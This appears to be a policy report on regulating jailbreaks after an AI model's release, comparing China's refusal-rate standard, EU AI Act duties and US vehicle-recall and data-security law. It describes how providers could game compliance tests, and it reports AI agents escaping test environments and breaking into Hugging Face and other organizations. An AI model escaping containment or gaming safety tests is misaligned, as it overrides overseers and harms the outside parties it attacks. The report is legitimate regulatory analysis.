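In principle, a fixed threshold with changing questions suits jailbreak testing. Lawmakers don't have to revise the threshold whenever attackers improve, and a 95% score means more each year if the questions get harder. But the provider chooses the questions and has a commercial reason to choose easy ones.

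The standard doesn't set a minimum number of new questions. The provider in the example could decide how many to add:

| New questions added | Refusal rate across the bank | At least 95%? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.3% | Yes |
| 28 | 95.0% | Yes, just |
| 50 | 93.6% | No |
| 100 | 90.8% | No |

The model is equally weak against the new technique in every row. The provider would satisfy the monthly refresh and keep its pass by adding ten questions. Scoring the new questions separately would solve this, because the result would be about 60% no matter how many old questions were in the bank.

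A service just below the limit can also pass by luck. If a model refuses 94% of a 500-question bank, a random sample of 300 has about a 17% chance of showing a refusal rate of at least 95%. The standard doesn't limit how many samples the provider may draw, and the chance that at least one of three passes is about 42%.

The provider could also train the model on the test questions. The standard suggests building a separate bank of prompts that produce risky answers, using it to improve the model, and testing again. It does not require the provider to keep those prompts out of the test banks. If the provider trained the model to refuse all 100 new questions, the refusal rate would recover to 97.5%, but similar prompts might still produce risky answers.

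The tests by Chinese officials partly make up for these weaknesses, because a provider can't train on questions it hasn't seen. A regulator that adopted the method for jailbreaks could also have an independent body write the new questions, keep some secret and run the test after each refresh.

### Political content

The bank of questions to refuse only has to cover two groups of risks, discrimination and content that violates "socialist core values". The latter includes subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, as well as terrorism and pornography. The bank of questions to answer includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider can't make its model refuse every question on these subjects.

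According to Bit Wise, the monthly updates are meant to reflect changing censorship directives. An update can add a new way of asking for something already forbidden, which makes the test harder, or a newly forbidden topic, which changes what the model has to refuse. In the second case, a service could fall below 95% even if no one has found a new attack. Lawmakers who copy the method should define the forbidden harms in the law and let testers change only the techniques.

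The Chinese test hardly covers the harms that led the US government to restrict Fable 5. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons, but set no test for either. The 2025 standard doesn't mention them. Questions about weapons could still fall under a general category for content that other laws prohibit.

### How well Chinese models resist jailbreaks

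The standard's tests don't require anyone to try to jailbreak the model, so a high score doesn't rule out a model that gives in easily under attack. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) gives results with and without jailbreaks for two models from DeepSeek, one of the companies that helped draft the 2025 standard:

| Model | Harmful answers to direct questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |
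| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |

V3.2 would score almost perfectly on direct questions. With jailbreaks, about 90.4% of its answers were harmless, barely above the Chinese minimum. The comparison is rough because the benchmark's questions differ from those in a provider's question bank.

The US government's testers got much worse results with an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-0528. Under a common jailbreak, it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US reference models, according to NIST. But TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that the testers ran downloaded copies of the model instead of using DeepSeek's own service. The Chinese filing covers the whole service, which may include keyword filters and other safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. Bit Wise notes, for example, that Chinese chatbots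 usually end the conversation after a refusal, which makes it harder to keep trying. The 94% figure is therefore only weak evidence about the filed service, though it is strong evidence about the model.

More recent results are mixed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, may be more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open models it had tested. But it also found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of US models. This is roughly what one would expect from a test that concentrates on political content, though these results can't establish the cause.

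CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The 2025 standard's appendix calls for question banks in every language a service supports, which the 2024 document did not. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that translated both documents, doubted in December 2025 that companies rushing to release new models would necessarily follow the standards.

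## The EU AI Act after a model is on the market

The EU's AI Act sets neither a minimum refusal rate like China's nor a maximum attack success rate. Its duties after release depend on whether a product is a high-risk AI system or a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. High-risk systems are intended for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, ranking emergency calls or running part of a medical device. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is one of them.

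Most jailbreaks fall under the second track. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so a chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because a criminal can get it to write malware. The first track still matters because it has the Act's fullest rules for a product that passed its assessment and later turns out to be vulnerable.

### Continuing duties for high-risk systems

Suppose a company sells a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and the system passes its assessment in March 2028. In October, people discover a way of phrasing a call that sends it to the top of the queue, ahead of more urgent calls.

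Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The system must also resist outsiders' attempts to change its use, output or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the full text with this year's amendments, which did not change Article 15.

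This requirement still applies after the sale, but the October discovery doesn't automatically put the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) in breach. The level of protection only has to be "appropriate", and an attack that nobody could have foreseen is weak evidence that the level was too low in March. Once the attack is circulating, the provider would find it much harder to argue that an unpatched system has appropriate protection. Technical standards are supposed to make "appropriate" testable, but they are late.

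Three other articles determine what happens next:

- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan, so that it can check whether the system still complies.
- Article 20 applies once the provider has reason to think that the system doesn't comply. It must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.
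- Article 44 limits certificates to four years for listed uses, such as biometric identification, and five years for AI in regulated products. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the certifying body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets.

The last rule would suit jailbreaks well because it lets the provider repair the system before losing its certificate. But it applies to few of the listed uses, because providers assess these products themselves, apart from some biometric systems. The emergency-call system, for example, would have no certificate.

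The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved their start from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and emergency calls. For AI in regulated products, they start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The rules that define a high-risk system start on the same dates, so in practice the duties to monitor these systems and report incidents also start then. The amendments also dropped a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, and it could use that guidance to tell providers to watch for new attacks as well as falling accuracy.

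### An order to fix a system that complies

Under Article 82, an authority can demand action even if the provider has done nothing wrong. The European Commission's *Article 82* gives the current text. The procedure has four steps:

1. A national authority evaluates the system and consults the body responsible for protecting fundamental rights.
2. It finds that the system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest.
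3. It must then require the company to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk without undue delay, and it may set a deadline. The provider has to fix every affected system it has supplied in the EU.
4. The member state informs the Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified.

In the emergency-call example, the authority would only have to establish that the system is now dangerous. It would not have to prove that the protection was inadequate in March, or that the provider should have known about the trick. The provider could accept the order without admitting a violation, which should make it less likely to dispute the finding. The vulnerability alone would not expose the provider to a fine, but it would be breaking the law if it ignored the order.

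The US government had no comparable procedure when it restricted Fable 5. Article 82 would have required an evaluation first and a review afterwards, but it would not have settled how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a restriction. Article 79, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, takes its definition of risk from general product law, under which a product presents a risk if its potential for harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. The authority therefore has to decide how much potential for harm is acceptable. The Cyber Resilience Act grants a similar power, but it is narrower because it requires a *significant* cybersecurity risk.

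The evaluation could also be slow, because neither Article 79 nor Article 82 sets a deadline for it. If an authority finds that a system does *not* comply, Article 79 gives the provider at most 15 working days to correct it. Article 82 has no such limit. An order that the system must "no longer" present the risk may be impossible to satisfy fully if variants of the attack keep working, so the authority would do better to order a specific result, such as a passed retest.

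### Is a new safety classifier a substantial modification?

The provider of the emergency-call system might respond to the October trick by adding a classifier that detects suspicious calls and ranks them lower. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

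The classifier doesn't alter the purpose, so the question is whether it affects compliance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, cites the Commission's *Blue Guide* on product rules. Under that guide, a software update can count as maintenance if it doesn't affect compliance, and a change is substantial, roughly, if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A classifier that only blocks attacks would not be a substantial change by that definition. But Schnurr also lists new filters, replaced guardrails and changed safety thresholds among the changes that may alter a system's risks.

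The answer therefore depends on the patch's side effects. If the emergency service handles a million genuine calls a year and the classifier wrongly downgrades 0.05% of them, 500 people a year will wait longer for help. If most of them have strong accents or speech impairments, the patch has also introduced a bias. It could then affect compliance with the accuracy requirement even though it makes the system more secure. A patch can also affect other systems. In one of Schnurr's examples, a routine update to a hospital's risk-scoring system makes two other systems that rely on its scores less reliable, although nobody has changed them.

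The rule could deter quick patches, because a substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment before the provider can supply it. Suppose a patch is ready in two days but an outside body needs eight weeks to assess it. If the provider waits, attackers can keep using the jailbreak for those eight weeks. The provider could disable the system in the meantime, as Article 20 allows, but an emergency service might not be able to do without it. The delay should be shorter for most listed uses, because the provider does the assessment itself. The *Blue Guide* also says that nobody needs to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect, though these are hard to identify in a language model. For listed uses, Article 46 lets an authority temporarily authorize a system before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health.

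A provider can avoid most of the problem by planning ahead, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment. The provider could describe in advance how it will add and retrain classifiers, which attacks each new version must stop and how many genuine requests it may wrongly block. An update within those limits would not be a substantial modification. The EU's certification scheme for security products similarly allows pre-approved patching.

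Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A very broad plan could let a provider weaken its safeguards later without a new assessment, so the plan should cover only updates that keep or improve the system's resistance to attack. He wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, and to align the test with the Cyber Resilience Act's, under which security fixes normally don't need a new assessment. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition of the term, but his proposal would also help users who are waiting for a patch. The Commission has planned guidelines on substantial modification, according to a list on IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments.

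The amended Act creates a second deterrent to fixing older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start is exempt until its design changes significantly. A provider that redesigned a weak safeguard in 2028 might therefore bring an exempt product under the whole Act, while leaving the weakness alone would keep it exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. For the rest, the Commission could remove the deterrent by stating that security fixes are not significant design changes.

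### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The second track has no certificates or conformity assessment. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model's cybersecurity. The Act's explanatory text lists circumvention of safety measures among the things that cybersecurity protection should take into account, so jailbreaks fall under this article much more clearly than under the Cyber Resilience Act.

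The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55. They promise safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, and the Code gives jailbreaking as an example. They also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

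A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasoning has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include:

- one of the conditions described in the report has occurred
- the model's capabilities or uses have changed materially
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- new developments suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

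A newly found jailbreak fits the last example if it shows that the safeguards are much weaker than the report assumed. A developer could also name the discovery of a jailbreak of a certain severity as one of its conditions for an update, which would avoid any argument over what "materially" means.

The Code also requires an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, but the developer can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. So if attackers improve while the model stays the same, the developer may never have to make the regular update, and only the triggers would require one.

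The developer decides whether a trigger applies. Anthropic thought Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so Anthropic could have concluded that its reasoning about Fable 5 still held. US officials thought the same finding justified taking the model offline. Under the Code, the developer should complete an update within a reasonable time after learning of the problem, but there is no fixed deadline. The developer should then send the update to the AI Office within five business days of completing it.

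The Code deters patches less than the high-risk rules do. If a deliberate change to a model requires an update, the developer must finish the risk assessment before releasing the change. Giving a model new tools might require one. A classifier that only blocks more attacks would normally support the developer's reasoning instead of undermining it, so the developer can release it at once.

Article 82 doesn't cover these models, but Article 93 gives the Commission a similar power. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary. The Commission doesn't have to find a violation before it asks for risk reduction. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

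### Does a harmless jailbreak have to be reported?

Both tracks require reports of serious incidents, with similar time limits. Article 73 sets the limits for high-risk systems, and the Code sets them for models.

| What the incident led to | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate period | 5 days |
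| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days (2 if the breach is widespread) | 15 days |

These are maximum periods, and they are much longer than the 24 hours the Cyber Resilience Act allows for a warning. The deadlines for high-risk systems start once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has found at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The first report may be incomplete. A provider that built a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model usually reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

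Article 73 also affects patches. Until it informs the authorities, the provider must not investigate the incident in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. If a jailbreak has led to a death, the provider should therefore send a short first report and keep a copy of the vulnerable version before changing anything. Neither step needs to delay an urgent fix by more than a few hours.

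A jailbreak that has harmed nobody is generally not a serious incident under the Act. The definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms. A researcher who gets weapons instructions from a model and sends them only to the developer has caused none of those harms. "Indirectly" would cover a power grid shutdown caused by malware that a criminal wrote with a jailbroken model, but the developer would have to learn that its model was involved before it could report the incident.

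Article 20 partly fills this gap for high-risk systems. A provider that learns that its system presents a risk must inform the authorities even if nobody has been hurt, so the company in the emergency-call example would probably have to report the October trick before it delayed an ambulance. For general-purpose models, the nearest equivalent is the updated model report, which depends on whether the developer thinks the jailbreak matters.

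Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, identify a wider gap. They conclude that a July incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about it. The incident involved no jailbreak, since OpenAI had switched off the classifiers for the test, but it suggests that reporting depends heavily on the outcome. If the models had escaped without breaking into anything, the same failure of containment would have been harder to fit into the definition.

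US state laws have a similar weakness. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find that three of the four kinds of reportable incident under the laws of California, New York and Illinois require actual harm. They argue that the duty to report should depend on how much the government would learn about the risks, and should cover unexpected events that expose failures of safety or security. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would then qualify even if only a tester had used it. To limit the burden, they suggest that developers send a simple notice first and give details after they have dealt with the problem.

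A rule requiring developers to report jailbreaks would still need a severity threshold, or they would have to report thousands of trivial ones. The Commission already has a form for reporting serious incidents involving models with systemic risk, and the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that using it is not an admission of wrongdoing. A jailbreak rule should include the same assurance for developers who report.

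*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research center GovAI, criticizes the EU rules for not requiring an independent investigation of incidents. After a jailbreak, the developer could therefore be the only one to decide what went wrong and whether the fix works.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It first used these powers that month, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

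The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked outside organizations, which became public in October. One case was the break-in at Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes a Euronews report that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since.

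Formal investigations may follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission says it has only sent requests and is still assessing the replies. The companies may have a defense, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. That defense wouldn't help a developer whose public model had been jailbroken.

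So far, the AI Office has asked questions but has not publicly ordered a fix or imposed a fine. Its best-known cases concern models that escaped from tests, not users who got past safeguards. Nobody yet knows how severe a jailbreak must be before the Office acts. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask that the EU be able to verify them. For jailbreaks, that would require testers who can repeat an attack on the patched model.

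Under the July amendments, the AI Office also supervises most AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, including the leading chatbots. If it investigates such a system, the provider can offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks them or the facts change materially. The US Commerce Secretary reserved a similar right when he let Fable 5 return, but the AI Office must publish its decision, so other developers can read what it accepted as a remedy.

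### A ban that depends on correcting misuse

The Act's most direct rule on jailbreaks bans AI systems, high-risk or not, that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It took effect on December 2, 2026. A system not intended for this is illegal only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that the provider has observed or others have reported.

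According to the explanatory text in the European Union's amending regulation, this misuse includes circumventing the safeguards, and safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. So a single successful jailbreak doesn't make an image generator illegal, but a provider that hears of one and does nothing risks the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

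This is a promising model for other jailbreaks because it judges the provider by its safeguards and its response. But it sets no deadline for correcting misuse and no test of whether the correction worked. It is also unclear whether the ban covers jailbreaks discovered after release. For providers, the ban applies to placing a system on the market or putting it into service, which the Act defines by first supply or use. A provider could argue that its safeguards were adequate on that day and that a technique discovered later is irrelevant. The reference to correcting reported misuse makes that argument weak, since most reports arrive after release, but no court has ruled on it.

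The rule only requires corrective measures that are reasonable for how the provider released the system, and the explanatory text gives open-source release as an example. The provider of an online service, which keeps control of the system, may also have to keep watching for misuse.

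## Vehicle recalls: a duty to fix without proof of fault

Under US law, a car maker that learns of a dangerous defect after sale must report it and repair it free of charge, whether or not the maker was to blame and even if the car met every standard when it left the factory. This recall system is the oldest and best-tested of its kind, and in 2026 it dealt with several faults in AI software.

### Failing a standard and having a defect

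The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gives the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) two grounds for ordering a recall. One is noncompliance with a federal safety standard, such as a maximum stopping distance. The other is a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In guidance on automated vehicles, NHTSA (2016) explains that it can order a recall for a defect even if no standard exists for the technology. It treats software as vehicle equipment and expects makers to deal with risks that emerge after a period of safe operation.

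Having two grounds for ordering a repair would also help with the model that passed a 1% limit in March and faced a new attack in October. The regulator could keep the March test unchanged, accept that the model still meets the limit, and order a repair because the new technique is dangerous. It would not have to decide what share of the test attempts should use the new technique.

Emissions law relies on the numeric limit instead. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certified a class of 1975 Chrysler cars at the production stage, then ordered a recall after finding that a substantial proportion of them failed the emission standards in use. In *Chrysler Corp. v. EPA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order even though many of the failures arose because the cars were hard to maintain properly. So a limit can keep binding a maker after certification. But the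 defect route is the better model for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak success rate depends on which attacks the tester includes, whereas an inspector can measure exhaust gases in much the same way every year.

### From discovery to repair

A typical recall has five steps:

1. The maker learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety, in the words of the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*. NHTSA can also make this decision itself, after hearing from the maker and anyone else with an interest.
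2. The maker reports to NHTSA within five working days of the decision. Under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the report must describe the defect, the risk and the affected vehicles. Details that the maker doesn't have yet can follow later.
3. The maker notifies owners within a reasonable time, and explains the danger and how to get a free repair.
4. The maker repairs the vehicle, replaces it, or refunds the price less depreciation. The U.S. Code's *49 USC 30120* lets the maker choose.
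5. The maker sends NHTSA progress reports every quarter for two years, then once a year for three more.

A maker can ask NHTSA to excuse it from a recall if the defect is inconsequential to safety. NHTSA must publish the request and let outsiders comment before it decides. A jailbreak rule could handle low-severity findings the same way. The developer could argue that a jailbreak was harmless but could not make the final decision.

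The five-day deadline starts when the maker makes its decision, not when the first accident happens, so a maker could gain time by delaying the decision. Such a delay would be hard to defend as good faith, and the maker's report must include a dated history of the complaints and other events behind the decision, so NHTSA can see how long the maker waited. A jailbreak rule could require the same history, starting with the date of the first outside report.

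A maker must repair a defect, but fines are mainly for failing to tell NHTSA or the owners about it. A maker that reports promptly therefore has less to fear than one that hides the problem. Repairs can be expensive, however, so the fine for delay has to exceed what the maker saves by waiting. In the early 1970s the fine was too small. The maximum was $400,000 for a related series of violations, or about 49 cents a wheel in a dispute over 810,000 truck wheels. Congress doubled the maximum in 1974 and has raised it much further since.

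### When failures amount to a defect

Those wheels led to the main court ruling on what counts as a defect, the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975). General Motors (GM) had fitted the wheels to about 200,000 pickup trucks in the 1960s, and some broke. Many owners had loaded their trucks with heavy campers. The government argued that a large number of failures amounted to a defect, whatever the cause. GM argued that failures counted only if the owner had stayed within the load limits.

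The court rejected both positions. It held that a vehicle is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation", and that normal operation includes misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. Failures from ordinary wear don't count. Once the government has shown a significant number of failures not explained by wear, the maker has to prove that they resulted from gross and unforeseeable abuse. The court's example of such abuse was loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds when its rated total weight was at most 6,700.

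A "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial. Whether a number is significant depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and how important the part is to safety. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 broken wheels, and a statistician projected that the total would have been 1,503 if the government had contacted every owner known to have reported a failure. The D.C. Circuit accepted this as significant, although it was only 0.05% to 0.19% of the wheels. A part can therefore easily meet a 1% failure limit and still be defective. The court didn't finally decide whether these wheels were defective, because GM was entitled to a trial on whether the overloading was unforeseeable.

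An AI developer would seem to have a weak case for calling a jailbreak gross abuse, like the 12,000-pound load, because the court judged what was foreseeable partly by past experience with comparable vehicles. Developers know that people will try to jailbreak their models, and pay testers to do it before release. They could have predicted that someone would find a technique, even if nobody could have predicted which one. But a careless truck owner is not trying to break the wheel, so the 1975 ruling gives little guidance on deliberate attacks. NHTSA also left cybersecurity for later guidance. A jailbreak law should therefore state that attacks count as foreseeable use.

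GM also claimed that it had met its duty by sending owners two letters about overloading. The court disagreed because the letters did not admit that the wheels had a defect. A developer's terms of use would be an even poorer substitute for a fix, because the people a jailbreaking ban is meant to stop are the least likely to obey it.

The case also shows that the recall system works quickly only when the maker cooperates. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported an accident to the government in September 1968, and more than six years later the courts still hadn't decided whether GM had to recall the wheels. Congress responded in 1974 by letting the regulator order a provisional notice to owners while a maker contests the case. A notice would do little about a jailbreak, so the regulator would need the power to order a temporary restriction.

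### What is a "significant" number of jailbreaks?

Wheels break one at a time, so the number of broken wheels gives some evidence of the quality of the rest, but the number of successful jailbreaks depends mostly on how many people have copied the technique.

Suppose a researcher privately finds a technique that works 60% of the time, and by Monday one attack has succeeded. On Tuesday someone posts it online. By Friday 1,000 people have tried it three times each, and about 940 of them have succeeded at least once. A regulator that counted successes would find one on Monday, which might be too few to matter, and more than 900 on Friday, when it would be too late to prevent the misuse. If it counted distinct techniques, it would find one on both days.

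Courts sometimes compare a car's failure rate with that of similar cars. Doing this for AI models has the same drawback as rating severity against rival models. If a jailbreak technique works on every comparable model, none looks unusually bad.

Under NHTSA's guidance, a software hazard with a known cause is a defect even if nothing has failed yet. Failures serve as evidence of a defect when the cause is unknown. A jailbreak that an independent tester can reproduce at will is similar to a hazard with a known cause, because the tester knows exactly which input triggers it, though perhaps not why that input works. One confirmed technique should therefore be enough to establish a defect.

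The regulator would still have to decide whether the defect is dangerous. For vehicles, NHTSA considers the future crashes and injuries a defect is likely to cause. It usually has to expect a "non-negligible" number, but courts have accepted an "exceedingly small" number for serious hazards such as engine fires. By that reasoning, a jailbreak that unlocks real help with a biological weapon would need a fix even if very few people were likely to use it, while one that unlocks textbook hacking advice might not need a fix however many people used it.

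### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed at least four recalls in 2026 for faults in its driving software. All involved situations that its cars had handled badly on the road.

| Fault | Interim measure | Recall | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into flooded roads | Restrictions from April 20 | Decided April 24 | Still in development when Waymo filed in May |
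| Entering freeway construction zones | Freeway limits after incidents in April, and again from May 19 | Decided June 8 | Installed June 16 to 29 |
| Misreading traffic directions from police or emergency staff | None reported | Filed November 19 | Finished November 6 |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | No freeway rides | Filed November 19 | Still in development in late November |

The flood recall followed a single incident. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car detected deep water on a 40 mph road on April 20 and slowed, but kept driving. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later it decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles, although it had no permanent fix. NHTSA recorded the restrictions as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final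 one.

A jailbreak rule that required quick containment and then a permanent repair would work much the same way. The government's June 12 demand that Anthropic fix Fable 5 or take it offline left much less room for containing the problem before repairing it.

The construction-zone recall took longer. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in April, then seven cars that drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on May 18. Waymo decided on a recall on June 8, 58 days after the first incident. It reported to NHTSA on June 12, within the five working days allowed. So a maker can report about two months after the first incident and still meet the deadline. The delay mattered less here because Waymo had restricted freeway driving in the meantime, though seven cars still entered construction zones after the first restrictions.

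Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, with software that was better at recognizing construction zones. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. California then called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Nobody was hurt in these incidents, and Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But a good overall record doesn't excuse a maker from a recall, because a recall concerns one particular hazard. An AI model that refuses almost every harmful request can likewise have one vulnerability that needs urgent repair.

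The closed-lane incidents resemble variants of a patched jailbreak, since the June update evidently left related situations unsolved. An earlier repair, for cars that drove past stopped school buses, may have failed too. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* states that every affected car had received its remedy by November 17, 2025. A year later NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, and most of the violations it is looking at came after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The law's reporting system tracks how many vehicles have received a remedy. For a jailbreak, the quarterly reports should instead give the results of new attacks on the patched model.

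### Open models and the copies that nobody fixes

Waymo reached its whole fleet within two weeks because it owns every car. When customers own the product, many never bring it in. A 1973 Senate report cited by the D.C. Circuit put the response rate at 75% when the maker paid for the repair, and at 7.6% in one case where GM refused to pay. The response can be low even when the repair is free. In 1969 GM offered new wheels for about 50,000 of the trucks in its dispute with the government, but by May 1974 it had replaced only 66,270 wheels, or about a third of the total at four wheels per truck.

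A developer can fix a model that runs on its own servers, much as Waymo can fix its own fleet. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, is harder to fix than any privately owned car, because attackers can keep the old version or remove the safeguards from the new one. Repairing the brakes on three-quarters of recalled cars removes roughly three-quarters of the danger, but the danger from an open-weight model may hardly change when three-quarters of the people who downloaded it install a safer version.

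None of the three remedies in vehicle law works for open models. The developer can't repair a copy it doesn't control, releasing a replacement doesn't delete the original, and a free download has no price to refund. A continuing duty to fix jailbreaks could therefore apply to the companies that host these models, to the developer's decision to release them, or to nobody.

Many companies host open models for paying customers. These hosts can add a classifier, restrict a feature and search their records for misuse. Vehicle law already divides duties among companies when several car makers install the same faulty part. The part's manufacturer has to report the defect and name the companies that bought the part, and each car maker has to report the defect for its own vehicles. By analogy, an open model's developer would warn registered hosts about a serious jailbreak, and each host would have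 to block it. Download sites could also be required to stop distributing the vulnerable version, much as NHTSA's rules prohibit dealers from selling new vehicles with a known defect. These duties would protect against casual misuse, but not against an attacker who runs a saved copy on private hardware.

The White House framework exempts open models, which roughly leaves nobody with the duty to fix them. That is reasonable for a model that would give attackers little help even without safeguards. For a more dangerous model, the exemption would give developers an incentive to release the files openly to escape the duty.

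For dangerous models, the remaining control is the decision whether to release them. Because the developer can't repair an open model's safeguards later, a regulator should assess the model as if those safeguards had already failed, by testing what it can do with its refusal training removed. If the result is acceptable, a jailbreak found later adds little to the risk the regulator has already accepted. If it isn't, the developer could still offer the model as an online service and respond to new attacks there. Researchers and small companies would then lose access to files that most of them would have used harmlessly. The tests also can't cover every ability that other people will add through further training.

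## When a later attack counts as a breach of data-security or product-liability law

Recall law makes a car maker repair a defect without deciding who was to blame. Once an attack has hurt someone, a court or agency also has to decide whether the company did wrong and whether it must pay. Under US data-security law, the answer mostly depends on whether the company acted reasonably, given what it knew or could have found out. The test under EU product-liability law is how safe the product was, so a manufacturer can owe compensation even if it acted reasonably.

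### Unfair practices and known holes

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In 2005 it began using the ban against companies with poor cybersecurity. The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), a federal appeals court ruling, sets out the test for unfairness. A practice is unfair only if:

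- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers
- consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves
- benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh the injury.

The court described this as a cost-benefit analysis that compares the likely harm at a given level of security with what stronger security would cost consumers. The discovery of a flaw can therefore matter a great deal even if the product stays the same.

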